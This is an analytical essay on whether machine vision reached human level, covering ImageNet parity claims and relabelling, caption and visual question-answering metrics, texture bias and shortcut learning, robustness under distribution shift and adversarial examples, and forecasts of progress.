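A fair test of human parity should also give the same result on new photographs of the same kind. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs, now called ImageNetV2. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, pictures from about the same years, and the same instructions to crowd workers. On these photographs, the best model's top-5 error rose from about 4% to about 10%. When only the first guess counted, its accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues equated the drop in accuracy with about five years of progress.

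Recht and colleagues concluded that the models lost accuracy because the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. The results don't support the more obvious explanation, that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones.

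If the new pictures are just harder, people should do worse on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this in a year-long experiment with five trained people. The five first labeled 40,000 images from the old and new sets with every category that applied. Then they took the full 1,000-category test. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) follows their scoring rules, which are to discard problematic images, accept an answer if the reviewers marked it correct or unclear, and average the accuracies of the individual categories.

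*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports that the people were equally accurate on the old and new photographs, while every model did worse on the new ones. Only the latest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five people. On the 590 object categories, people were still more accurate than the best model, by 4 points on the old photographs and by 10 or 11 points on the new ones (copies of the paper differ). If the best person and the best models were level overall, the models must have been ahead on the other 410 categories, which are mostly animals. People and machines had the same relative strengths in 2014. Shankar and colleagues warned that direct comparisons of accuracy may overstate how well machines do.

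*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) offers a competing explanation, attributing a substantial part of the models' losses to the number of ImageNetV2 pictures that show several objects, where a model can lose a point for a valid answer. This probably explains some of the losses, but it cannot explain all of them, because Shankar's team accepted any valid label and the models still did worse.

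### Better labels

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the existing 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public and on which most researchers report their results. The team used six image models to propose labels for each picture. They kept the original label on about half of the pictures, where all six models' predictions matched it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five crowd workers judged whether each proposed label applied. A picture could end up with several correct labels.

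Scored as predictions against the new labels, the original ImageNet labels are right on 90.02% of the pictures. The two best models scored 90.55% and 90.54%. So by about 2020 these models agreed with the workers' judgement slightly more often than the original labels did, and a model's disagreement with an original label was no longer good evidence of a mistake. One of the two models was among the six that proposed labels, which may have helped it, but the other was not. A simple majority vote among the workers missed 28% of the labels that computer vision experts accepted, though Beyer and colleagues used a better method to combine the votes.

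The new labels also help explain how models gained their last few points of accuracy on the old ones. A photograph of a desktop computer usually shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk too, all ImageNet categories. A system that picked one of the correct categories at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the strongest models matched it 71% of the time, because they had learned which object ImageNet's labels tend to name. Each extra point on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

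Top-5 scoring makes up for most of these mix-ups, but *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that it also inflates accuracy on pictures of a single object, because four of the five guesses can be plainly wrong. The same paper found that in nearly a third of the pictures with several objects, the official label did not match the object people thought was most likely the main one.

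For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), expert labellers reviewed the remaining mistakes and merged overlapping categories. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that in such a review, nearly half of the supposed errors were valid alternative labels, but human reviewers could easily spot about 40% of the errors of even the most advanced models. Old scores therefore understate how often the models are right, and they don't show that some of the remaining errors are ones hardly any person would make.

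### When did machines pass people?

The answer depends on which people and which scoring rule:

| Human standard | Human result | When machines passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people, top-5 | 19% error | 2012 (16.4%) |
| Best of the five untrained people, top-5 | 11% error | 2014 (6.7%) |
| One trained annotator, top-5 | 5.1% error | Nominally February 2015 (4.94%), clearly December 2015 (3.57%) |
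| Guess for an ideal group of experts, top-5 | about 3% error | 2016 or 2017 (about 3%, then 2.25%) |
| Best of five trained people, any valid label accepted | about level with the best models of 2020 | Around 2020 |
| Trained people, any valid label accepted, 590 object categories only | 4 points ahead of the best model | Not by 2020 |

Defenders of the 2015 claim can reply that it was only about this test. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on PASCAL VOC pictures that are trivial for people. They also listed their system's worst categories, including "letter opener", with an error rate of 49%. The claim also soon held by a wide margin. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) compares ResNet's 3.57% error rate with about 5% for people, and the 2017 winner's error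 rate was less than half the human figure.

This reply is mostly right. The February papers showed machines tying with one diligent person, which was remarkable given that the winning system of 2011 had missed a quarter of the images. The machines' later lead is also real, but only at predicting ImageNet's labels, which partly rewards knowing dog breeds and the labellers' habits. None of these results showed that a machine could see what a person sees in an ordinary photograph.

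In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the contest, wrote that people would soon outperform the best models only with significant effort, expertise and time, but they gave no date. By the end of 2015 the best models were beating even a trained person who spent a minute on each picture. Karpathy wrote after the February results that he had not expected such rapid progress, so he had underestimated the machines for the second time in four years. A 2014 forecast that machines would match humans on ImageNet by the end of 2015 would have been correct against the published human score, but about five years too early against the best of Shankar's five labellers.

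## Did machines reach human level at describing images and answering questions about them?

Machines overtook people on the tests that companies cited, in 2015 and 2020 at describing images and in 2021 at answering questions about them. The 2015 score is the least convincing, because human judges still preferred captions written by people by a wide margin. On the question-answering test, systems could earn some of their points by knowing the usual answer. By 2025 the best systems wrote descriptions that judges liked about as well as people's, and they could explain some visual jokes, an ability Karpathy had thought very remote in 2012. They still made basic mistakes about what was in the picture.

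### The president's foot on the scale

In August 2010 Barack Obama put his toe on a scale while his trip director, Marvin Nicholson, was weighing himself, and the White House photographer caught the moment. In October 2012, in the same autumn as AlexNet's win, Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, used the photograph to show how much a machine would have to know to see the joke. In shortened form, a viewer has to work out that:

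- the people are in a hallway, and some of them are only reflections in mirrors;
- one face, a few pixels across, is Obama's;
- a man is standing on a scale, which is barely visible, so his pose has to give it away;
- Obama's foot is on the scale, and pressing on it raises the reading;
- the man cannot see this, probably cares about his weight, and is about to be confused;
- the people behind him find this funny, and it is funnier because the culprit is the president.

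The scene was a locker room at the University of Texas, not a hallway, according to the photograph's caption as given in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024). So even the human reading contained a small error, though it didn't affect the joke.

Karpathy concluded that the field was "very, very far" from this, but he gave no date, so his reasons are easier to check than the forecast itself. He noted that the standard tests covered only assigning labels and drawing boxes around objects. He doubted that much more data and a few better training tricks would be enough, because he could not see where a machine would get data on something like how a scale works. He suspected that machines might need bodies and years of experience in the world.

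Work on visual humour was still at an early stage in 2015. *We Are Humor Beings*, a study from that year, noted that other recent systems chose text to go with a meme or cartoon but did not predict whether a scene was funny.

### What vision-language models made of the joke

In May 2022, DeepMind researcher Roman Ring posted a conversation in which Flamingo, the company's vision-language model, answered questions about the photograph. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT*, Karpathy found it "not exactly convincing, but cute". Some answers were wrong or imprecise, and the questions were strongly leading. Karpathy could not tell whether Flamingo had got the joke, but thought it was clearly on track to.

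Flamingo got the missing knowledge from two networks that were already trained and from the material used to connect them. The first network turns a picture into a list of vectors. It was trained on pictures paired with text to give a picture and its own text similar vectors, and mismatched pairs different ones. The second, a language model trained on text alone, writes the answer one word fragment at a time. New layers inserted into the language model let it use the picture's vectors as it writes. The two original networks stay fixed while these layers train on material that includes web pages with their pictures in place, 1.8 billion images with short descriptions, and 27 million short videos.

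The language model has 70 billion of Flamingo's 80 billion adjustable numbers, and the network that processes the picture has 435 million, or about half a percent. *Flamingo* (2022) also reports that when the language model learned from a smaller and less carefully filtered body of text, overall performance fell by 7.9%. There were notable losses at answering questions, but captions for ordinary photographs were about as good as before. A machine could therefore learn much of what it needs to know about scales and vanity from text, without having a body. Karpathy had included "maybe text" among the sources of data that he expected to be insufficient.

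GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows it explaining a meme of chicken nuggets arranged like a world map, under a caption about the beauty of the earth from space. *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023) shows it explaining a clip, given as stills, about how much a man has spent on his dog. The answers are impressive, but the developers and researchers chose the examples, and both jokes, unlike the Obama photograph, include written words that convey much of the meaning.

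GPT-4 did worse in a larger test. A revised version of *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) compared its explanations of captioned *New Yorker* cartoons with a person's. All three judges preferred GPT-4's explanation in only 8 of 130 cases. GPT-4 worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, so its difficulty was with the humour, not the drawing.

The photograph is now a poor test. Its official caption reveals the joke, and Karpathy's essay explains it point by point. Both have been on the web for more than a decade, so a model may have been trained on the answer. Correctly explaining a new photograph with the same kind of joke would be better evidence. Identifying Obama, one item on Karpathy's list, has also become a matter of company policy. When Woolf (2025) showed several models a picture of him, most named him, but GPT and Claude declined to.

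Karpathy was too pessimistic if "very, very far" meant several decades, since by his own account a system was on track in less than ten years, but he was right if it meant that nobody in 2012 knew how to build such a system.

### How captions are scored

Around the end of 2014, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and several universities published captioning systems at almost the same time, according to FastML's *what you wanted to know about ai*. Many captions can be correct for one picture, so researchers needed an automatic way to score them. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) proposed comparing a caption with several that people had written for the same image.

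CIDEr breaks each caption into all its sequences of one, two, three and four words. Each sequence gets a weight:

weight = share of the caption's sequences × log(number of images ÷ number of images whose human captions contain the sequence).

A phrase that people use for nearly every picture therefore counts for much less than a distinctive one. For each length, the program treats the weights as a vector and computes the cosine of the angle between the machine caption's vector and each human caption's. The cosine is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the captions share no sequence of that length. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes CIDEr as the average of these cosines over the human captions and the four lengths. Contests use a rescaled version whose maximum is not 100.

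Suppose two people describe the Obama photograph as "a group of men in suits standing in a hallway" and "a man standing on a scale in a hallway". A machine produces "a group of men standing in a hallway", and six of its seven two-word sequences appear in the first human caption. A third person writes "the president sneaks his foot onto a colleague's scale", which shares no two-word sequence with either human caption and matches them only on the words "a" and "scale". The machine's caption scores much higher, although most readers would prefer the one that contains the joke.

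Five automatic entries outscored people on CIDEr, an automatic metric, in the 2015 captioning contest on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with several human captions each. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in *Show and Tell*, reported a score of 94.3 for Google's entry and 85.4 for people. But when human judges compared captions directly, they rated Google's as equal to or better than a person's in 27% of cases, compared with 64% for captions by other people. The organisers ranked the entries by the judges' answers, so they did not treat a higher CIDEr score as a win over people.

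Vedantam and colleagues claimed only that CIDEr matched human judgement better than existing automatic measures. CIDEr may still rank machines sensibly against one another, but it is unreliable for comparing machines with people, because a system trained on thousands of captions learns the most typical wording, while a person writes whatever seems worth saying.

### Microsoft's claim of 2020

In October 2020 Microsoft announced a system that, it said, described images as well as people do. The test was nocaps, which has 15,100 photographs and includes nearly 400 kinds of object that hardly ever appear in COCO's captions. Each photograph has eleven human captions, ten for scoring and one to provide the human score. Microsoft's system first learned the names of many objects from pictures with simple tags, and then learned to write sentences from COCO. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *VIVO*,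 gave these CIDEr scores:

| Photographs in nocaps | People | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects familiar from COCO | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| Familiar and new objects together | 84.6 | 87.8 |
| Only new objects | 91.6 | 80.1 |
| All | 85.3 | 86.6 |

The system's overall lead of 1.3 points comes from the photographs with familiar objects. Nocaps was designed to test whether systems can describe new objects, and on photographs with only new objects the system scored 11.5 points below the human captions. Because the claim relied on CIDEr scores, even the lead on familiar objects does not show that people would have preferred the system's captions.

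The better evidence for parity came later, from human judges. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected more than 6,000 comparisons between pairs of detailed descriptions and found that leading models such as GPT-4o matched or even surpassed people. CIDEr would have missed this because a long description contains many word sequences that no short reference caption has, which lowers its cosine similarity to the references however accurate it is.

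### Answering questions without looking

In visual question answering, or VQA, the system gets a photograph and a question such as "What colour is the bus?" The main dataset has ten human answers to each question. An answer gets full marks if at least three people gave it, and partial marks if one or two did.

A system could do surprisingly well on the first version without using the picture. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87% on those questions. People had looked at the pictures while writing the questions, so they seldom asked about a clock unless the picture contained one.

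To correct this, Goyal's team showed workers a question, its picture and 24 similar pictures, and asked them to pick one of the 24 for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The new dataset, VQA v2, includes both the original picture and the chosen one. A system that ignores the picture gives the same answer for both, so it can get at most one fully right.

This reduced the problem but did not remove it. A program given only the questions still scored 44% on VQA v2, while one of the best systems of the time, which was also given the pictures, scored 62%. Always answering "yes" scored 26%. Workers could not find a suitable second picture for every question, and balanced pairs do not make all answers equally common.

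*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2018) rearranged the same data so that the usual answer to each type of question differed between training and testing. If most sports questions in training had the answer "tennis", most in the test might have "skiing". One well-known system's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, showing that it had relied heavily on which answers were common in training.

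In 2021 Alibaba claimed human parity on VQA v2. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reported 81.26% for its system and 80.83% for people. With roughly 100,000 questions in the test, chance moves such a score by only about 0.1 points. The lead is therefore too large to plausibly be an accident of which questions were included, though Microsoft's first lead on ImageNet in 2015 could have been.

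The human score is a weak basis for comparison because people lose nearly a fifth of the marks, largely by wording their answers differently or disagreeing about unclear questions. Someone who writes "couch" when the others wrote "sofa" gets no credit, whereas a machine can learn from the training answers which word is more common. The system also benefited from learning how often each answer usually occurs, since VQA v2's test questions resemble its training questions. Alibaba had also added a separate component for reading clocks. Its claim is true of the test as scored, but it is weak evidence that the system saw as well as a person.

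The shortcut persisted in large vision-language models. *Flamingo* describes answers that seem likely from the text alone but are wrong for the picture, and suggests that biases carried over from the language model may be a cause. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to an animal. Five leading models counted correctly on the unaltered pictures but averaged 17% accuracy on the altered ones. About three quarters of the wrong answers were the familiar number. Goyal's team had balanced one dataset with pairs of pictures, but such pairs can't offset the far larger number of three-striped logos in training data drawn from much of the web.

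### Elementary perception

Other tests use tasks that people can do by sight, without special knowledge. *Vision language models are blind* (July 2024) tested four models on seven such tasks, including counting shapes and spotting where they intersect. It likened their vision at best to a short-sighted person's. Willison (2024) objected to the title and framing. The objection has some merit, because the tasks were mainly geometric and the same models could describe an ordinary photograph well.

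*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* tested a wider range of skills by turning standard vision tasks into questions that a chat model can answer. To locate a sheep, for example, the program cuts the picture into a grid, asks the model about each piece, discards those without a sheep, and repeats. The general models were respectable at every task but far worse than the best specialised systems. They were notably better at identifying things than at judging shape and depth. The method may understate what the models can do, because an error in one step carries over to the next.

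In ClockBench (Safar, 2025), people read analogue clocks correctly 89.1% of the time, while the best of 11 models scored 13.3% when the benchmark launched in September 2025. *BabyVision* (2026) consists of 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle or finding the piece that differs. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best model when the benchmark launched in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. Stronger models have appeared since, so both gaps have probably narrowed.

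ZeroBench (2025) is less informative about the distance from human level. All 20 models tested at launch scored zero on its 100 questions because it included only questions that the models of the time could not answer. The test is more useful for tracking later models than for measuring how badly the first ones performed.

These results are consistent with Flamingo's design, which attached a very large language model to a small visual network, though later systems differ and many don't publish the sizes of their components. In 2012, the items on Karpathy's list about physics, embarrassment and the dignity of a president looked like the deep part of the problem, but models learned a good deal about them from text. Another item, noticing that a foot is just touching a scale, is closer to what the perception tests measure, and the models of early 2026 were still well behind adults on those tests.

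Microsoft's claim about captions has therefore come true in the sense that matters to a reader, though about five years after Microsoft made it and on different evidence. Alibaba's claim was correct about its benchmark in 2021. People tend to take it more broadly, to mean that a machine can answer any question a person could answer by looking at an image, which was false then and was still false in January 2026.

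## Did larger models overcome the brittleness of machine vision?

Larger models overcame part of it. A vision model can do well on one collection of photographs and much worse on others that people find just as easy. In the late 2010s several researchers argued that more data and larger networks would not fix this. They were mostly wrong about blurred, noisy or restyled pictures, on which the best large models matched people in laboratory tests by 2021, but they have been mostly right about pictures altered on purpose to fool a model.

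### The case against scale

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued in *Deep Learning* (2018) that neural networks can handle cases that fall between their training examples but cannot reliably handle cases outside them. He based this partly on a small experiment he had run in 1997, in which he trained networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, answering 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so no training example ended in 1. Adding more units or layers did not help.

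Marcus thought image recognition had the same weakness. Models had mistaken yellow and black stripes for a school bus, a parking sign covered in stickers for a full refrigerator, and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Researchers had known for four years that small alterations could fool networks, and Marcus wrote that no one had found a robust solution. He concluded that the field needed other kinds of methods and that deep learning might be "approaching a wall". He also quoted François Chollet, then at Google, who said in December 2017 that vision had already reached diminishing returns.

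Marcus gave no date and named no test, so his prediction is hard to score. He also conceded that deep learning is valuable for perceptual classification when data are plentiful, and that adding altered copies of training examples to make the data more varied works better for images than for language.

### Texture and shortcuts

One experiment showed how a network could be very accurate on ImageNet and still be brittle. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program to repaint pictures of objects with the texture of something else, so that a cat kept its outline but had an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such pictures and asked people and four networks what each one showed. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks, and the percentages here count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People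 chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, and ResNet-50, a smaller version of Microsoft's 2015 design, 22.1%. ResNet-50 was much better at ImageNet than AlexNet, but its answers were less like people's.

Classifying ImageNet images doesn't require much knowledge of shape. A network given only patches 9 pixels square, with no information about how they fitted together, still had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0%. Repainting all the ImageNet images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which makes texture useless as a clue, reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 92.9% to 16.4%.

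The team then trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. It classified by shape 81% of the time and scored 79.0% on repainted pictures and 82.6% on ordinary ones. It also handled almost all the distortions they tried better than the ordinary network did, with the exception of blur, though it had trained on none of them. Both networks had the same design and the same number of training pictures, which means much of the brittleness came from the kind of pictures in the training set. This counts against the view that more of the same pictures would help, and also against the view that the network design was at fault.

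Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) developed this into a general account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a rule that works on the standard test but fails when conditions change. In their simplest example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. It does very well on new pictures of the same kind but fails when the stars and moons switch corners, because it has learned their positions and not their shapes. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot reveal this failure.

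Networks failed to recognise cows on a beach because most cows in their training pictures stood on grass. A program for detecting pneumonia in X-rays did worse at new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Geirhos and his co-authors claimed that such shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. A dataset with ten times as many photographs of cows will still mostly show them on grass.

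But a training set ten times as large will also contain ten times as many cows on beaches. The opposing view rests mainly on this point. If the training data cover enough of the world, few pictures will fall outside them, and a large network has the capacity to learn the rare cases too. Marcus himself conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. Others were optimistic without making this argument explicitly. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, wrote that AI could probably automate most mental tasks that take a person less than a second, either now or in the near future. Marcus replied that no healthy person would mistake a turtle for a rifle.

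### Three kinds of brittleness

The dispute covers three problems that turned out to have different histories.

Natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test pictures that nobody introduced by tampering with a file. The re-collected ImageNet photographs, on which the best model lost 11 points, are a mild case. Harder collections followed:

- ObjectNet varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of objects in a controlled way, so that researchers can separate their effects.
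- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that several leading models consistently got wrong. Its makers chose the pictures for their difficulty, so a low score on it says little about how often a model fails in ordinary use.
- ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs with other depictions, such as paintings and drawings.

Corruptions are changes, such as noise and blur, that degrade a picture but aren't designed to fool a model. ImageNet-C applies 15 of them to the standard test images, so it takes little effort to run and the correct label for each image stays the same.

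An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly to people, to make a particular model misread it. In 2020, Geirhos described such images as the worst case of distribution shift and partly a result of shortcuts, because the alteration changes faint patterns that the network relies on but people don't notice. A model that handles most blurred photographs is useful even if it fails on some, but being right on most pictures gives little protection against an attacker who can search for the failures.

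### CLIP and broader data

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from about 400 million pictures and their captions from the web instead of from a fixed list of categories. It has one network for pictures and another for text, trained together to give a picture and its own caption similar vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a cow", one for each category, and picks the closest.

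CLIP can be tested on ImageNet without having trained on its labels, so it has less chance to learn patterns specific to that dataset. OpenAI reported that CLIP closed up to three quarters of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural distribution shift. Even as a best case, this was a large improvement on a problem that Marcus had thought would need a different kind of method.

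CLIP's success does not quite refute Marcus's claim that networks fail outside their training data, because CLIP may have succeeded by being trained on a far wider range of images. The web is full of captioned drawings, paintings and toys, so sketches like those in ImageNet-Sketch were probably in CLIP's training data, though not in that of a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The difference hardly matters for someone searching a photo library, but it matters more for a robot or a car that may meet something no one has photographed.

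### Machines against people, at a glance

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test of whether that gap was closing. The researchers collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures and gave the same pictures to 52 models. Five of the sets consisted of sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, restyled pictures, and pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. The other twelve degraded the pictures step by step, for example by adding more noise or blur. People and models chose among 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog and airplane, so knowledge of dog breeds gave the models no advantage.

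The best models matched or beat the people on most of the 17 sets. One of them, a vision transformer trained on 14 million images, had a higher average accuracy across all the sets than the people did. A vision transformer is a network that cuts a picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other.

The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. The researchers limited the time because the networks process a picture in a single pass, whereas a person who keeps looking can reconsider. This is a fair way to compare the first stage of vision, but it sets a lower human standard than daily life would. Karpathy, by comparison, took about a minute per picture on ImageNet.

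The models also made different mistakes from people. To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues asked how often a person and a model were both right or both wrong on the same picture, compared with how often this would happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If a person and a model are each right on 80% of pictures and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Error consistency is the agreement above that chance level, divided by the most there could be. If they agree on 84% of pictures, it is (84 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.5. A value of 1 means that they fail on the same pictures, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would produce. In the experiment, models agreed with one another on which pictures were hard, even when they had learned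 in very different ways, but agreed much less with people. So some large models had become about as accurate as people on degraded pictures without recognising them in the same way, and it would be risky to assume that they fail only where a person would.

### Was it the data or the size?

The 52 models differed in training method, design and amount of training data, and the amount of data had the largest effect. Fairly standard networks trained on 14 million, 300 million or 940 million images did better than a small vision transformer trained on about one million. Design also helped, since the transformers trained on one million images beat the standard networks trained on the same number.

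Learning without labels did not help by itself. Eight self-supervised models did about as well as models trained with labels, except that three of the eight did better on noise, low contrast and one kind of filtering. The team traced that advantage to the way the three models' training pictures had been altered. Networks trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way did just as well. Marcus had listed learning without labels among the directions worth trying but doubted it would solve the underlying problems, and on this evidence he was right.

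These findings are compatible with the claim, made a year earlier by some of the same researchers, that shortcuts survive when datasets grow. A model can become much more accurate on altered pictures while still using cues that people would not, and the low overlap in errors suggests that this happened. But a reader in 2020 would probably have taken the claim to mean that larger datasets would not help much, which turned out to be wrong.

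Larger networks seem to help too. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer more than five times as large as any comparable one before it. They reported that robustness improved with scale and that the model's preference for shape over texture was closer to people's than that of any earlier model. The developers, including Robert Geirhos, who had led the work on texture bias, made this assessment themselves. Since a larger network can also make better use of a larger dataset, a result like this does not show how much size alone would have achieved.

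The variety of training pictures can also matter separately from their number. The repainted ImageNet had no more pictures than the original, but training on it made a network less brittle. CLIP's success cannot show whether size, variety or training method mattered most, because its web data was both larger and more varied and it was also trained differently. The evidence better supports an explanation based on broader data and larger models than one based on size alone.

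### Adversarial examples and the cost of defending against them

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the training program repeatedly produces altered images that fool the current network and teaches it the right answers. This makes a network harder to fool with small alterations, but in Geirhos's 2021 tests, the more strongly a network had been trained this way, the worse it coped with random noise and other ordinary degradations. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

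The adversarially trained networks relied more on shape than nearly all the others. In 2018, a preference for shape had gone together with robustness to distortions, and it looked like the cause. Here the preference got stronger while robustness to distortions got worse, so a preference for shape cannot be enough to make a network robust to them. Robustness should therefore not be forecast as a single quantity, because a method can improve one kind while making another worse. All five adversarially trained networks had the same fairly small design, though, so larger ones might not lose robustness to distortions in the same way.

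### The 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned one of the few sets of dated, numerical forecasts about robustness. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best published score on four tests as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

Two of the tests were about vision. Something-Something v2 consists of short clips of people doing simple things with objects, such as pushing something off a table, and the system has to name the action. The other used CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs on which Karpathy had tested himself. It measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still gets right after an attacker has altered them within a small fixed limit. The remaining two tests, MATH and MMLU, consisted of competition mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions.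 The first results came in July 2022:

| Test | Central forecast for June 2022 (%) | Outcome (%) | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |

Progress was faster than forecast on the three tests of capability and slower on the only test of robustness. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety was improving more slowly than capability. The two vision results were towards the edge of the forecast distributions, but forecasters had given them a reasonable chance, whereas the MATH and MMLU results were outside the 90% intervals. So the contest clearly shows that forecasters underestimated progress on language and mathematics, but its only evidence about robustness is a single miss of 3.8 points in one year,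 which might have been bad luck.

The forecasters also had little reason to work hard. Each test's $5,000 prize fund was spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per person for each yearly question. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, which probably made the forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. Steinhardt thought typical machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but no one had recorded their predictions in advance.

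Eli Lifland, one of the participants, expected slower progress than the crowd on all four tests. He was right to differ from the crowd in that direction on robustness, but wrong on the other three. Someone who expected slow AI progress in general could therefore have been right about adversarial examples without knowing anything particular about them. According to his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland came 70th of 146 forecasters in the 2022 round, slightly above average.

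*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored only the second-year forecasts for MATH and MMLU, so it added nothing on vision. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted much too low a score on MMLU, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd predicted both results fairly well.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising, but slowly. By 2024 the best published scores were only in the mid-70s, so an attacker could still make the strongest models fail on about a quarter of the images. The best models' error rate on unaltered images had been below 1% for years. The test allows the attacker only small changes, and people can easily recognize most of the altered pictures.

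### Whose prediction held?

The people who expected scale to make vision models robust to image corruptions were right. This took about three years, less time than the critics' tone in 2018 suggested, and the improvement came largely from more training data rather than the new kind of method Marcus had called for. Chollet's remark about diminishing returns in vision also looks premature, since CLIP and the large vision transformers came after it.

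Scale greatly reduced errors under natural distribution shift but did not eliminate them. The altered logos and animals that leading vision-language models got wrong in 2025 are examples of this kind of shift, since they are ordinary objects with one unfamiliar detail. A model that gives the usual number of stripes or legs is making the same sort of error as one that looks for grass to find a cow. This is good evidence for the 2020 claim that shortcuts persist in very large datasets, although the shortcut now comes from what is usual in the world rather than from the quirks of one dataset.

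Marcus's complaint about adversarial examples has held up best. He wrote in 2018 that four years of active research had produced no robust solution, and by 2024 there was still none, even for images 32 pixels wide.

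## Did researchers foresee text-to-image generation?

The 2016 and 2019 surveys of machine-learning researchers did not include a question about text-to-image generation, so we cannot tell from them whether researchers foresaw it. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 tasks, including writing a bestseller and composing a pop hit. By 2022, anyone with a good home computer could generate a picture from a written description. Three of the 32 tasks involved images. The one closest to image generation, producing a video of a scene from a new angle, was achieved years before the researchers' median forecast. This suggests, but does not show, that they would have predicted too late a date for text-to-image generation as well.

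### Three tasks about images

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 21% replied, in May and June 2016. Each respondent got only four of the 32 tasks, so the forecast for a task rests on a few dozen people, many of whom probably did not work on images. The full wording is in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The image tasks were:

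- Recognising an object after one labelled picture. The system sees a single picture of a platypus, say, and must then recognise platypuses in nature photographs as well as a typical person could. It may train on labelled pictures of other things. Networks at the time often needed hundreds of examples.
- Sorting pictures into unseen classes. The system trains on labelled pictures of some kinds of object and must then group pictures of completely different kinds correctly. The classes should resemble ImageNet's.
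- Showing a scene from a new angle. The system gets a short video and must build a 3D model good enough to produce a realistic video from a substantially different angle. The example is a walk through a house, made from a video that took a very different path.

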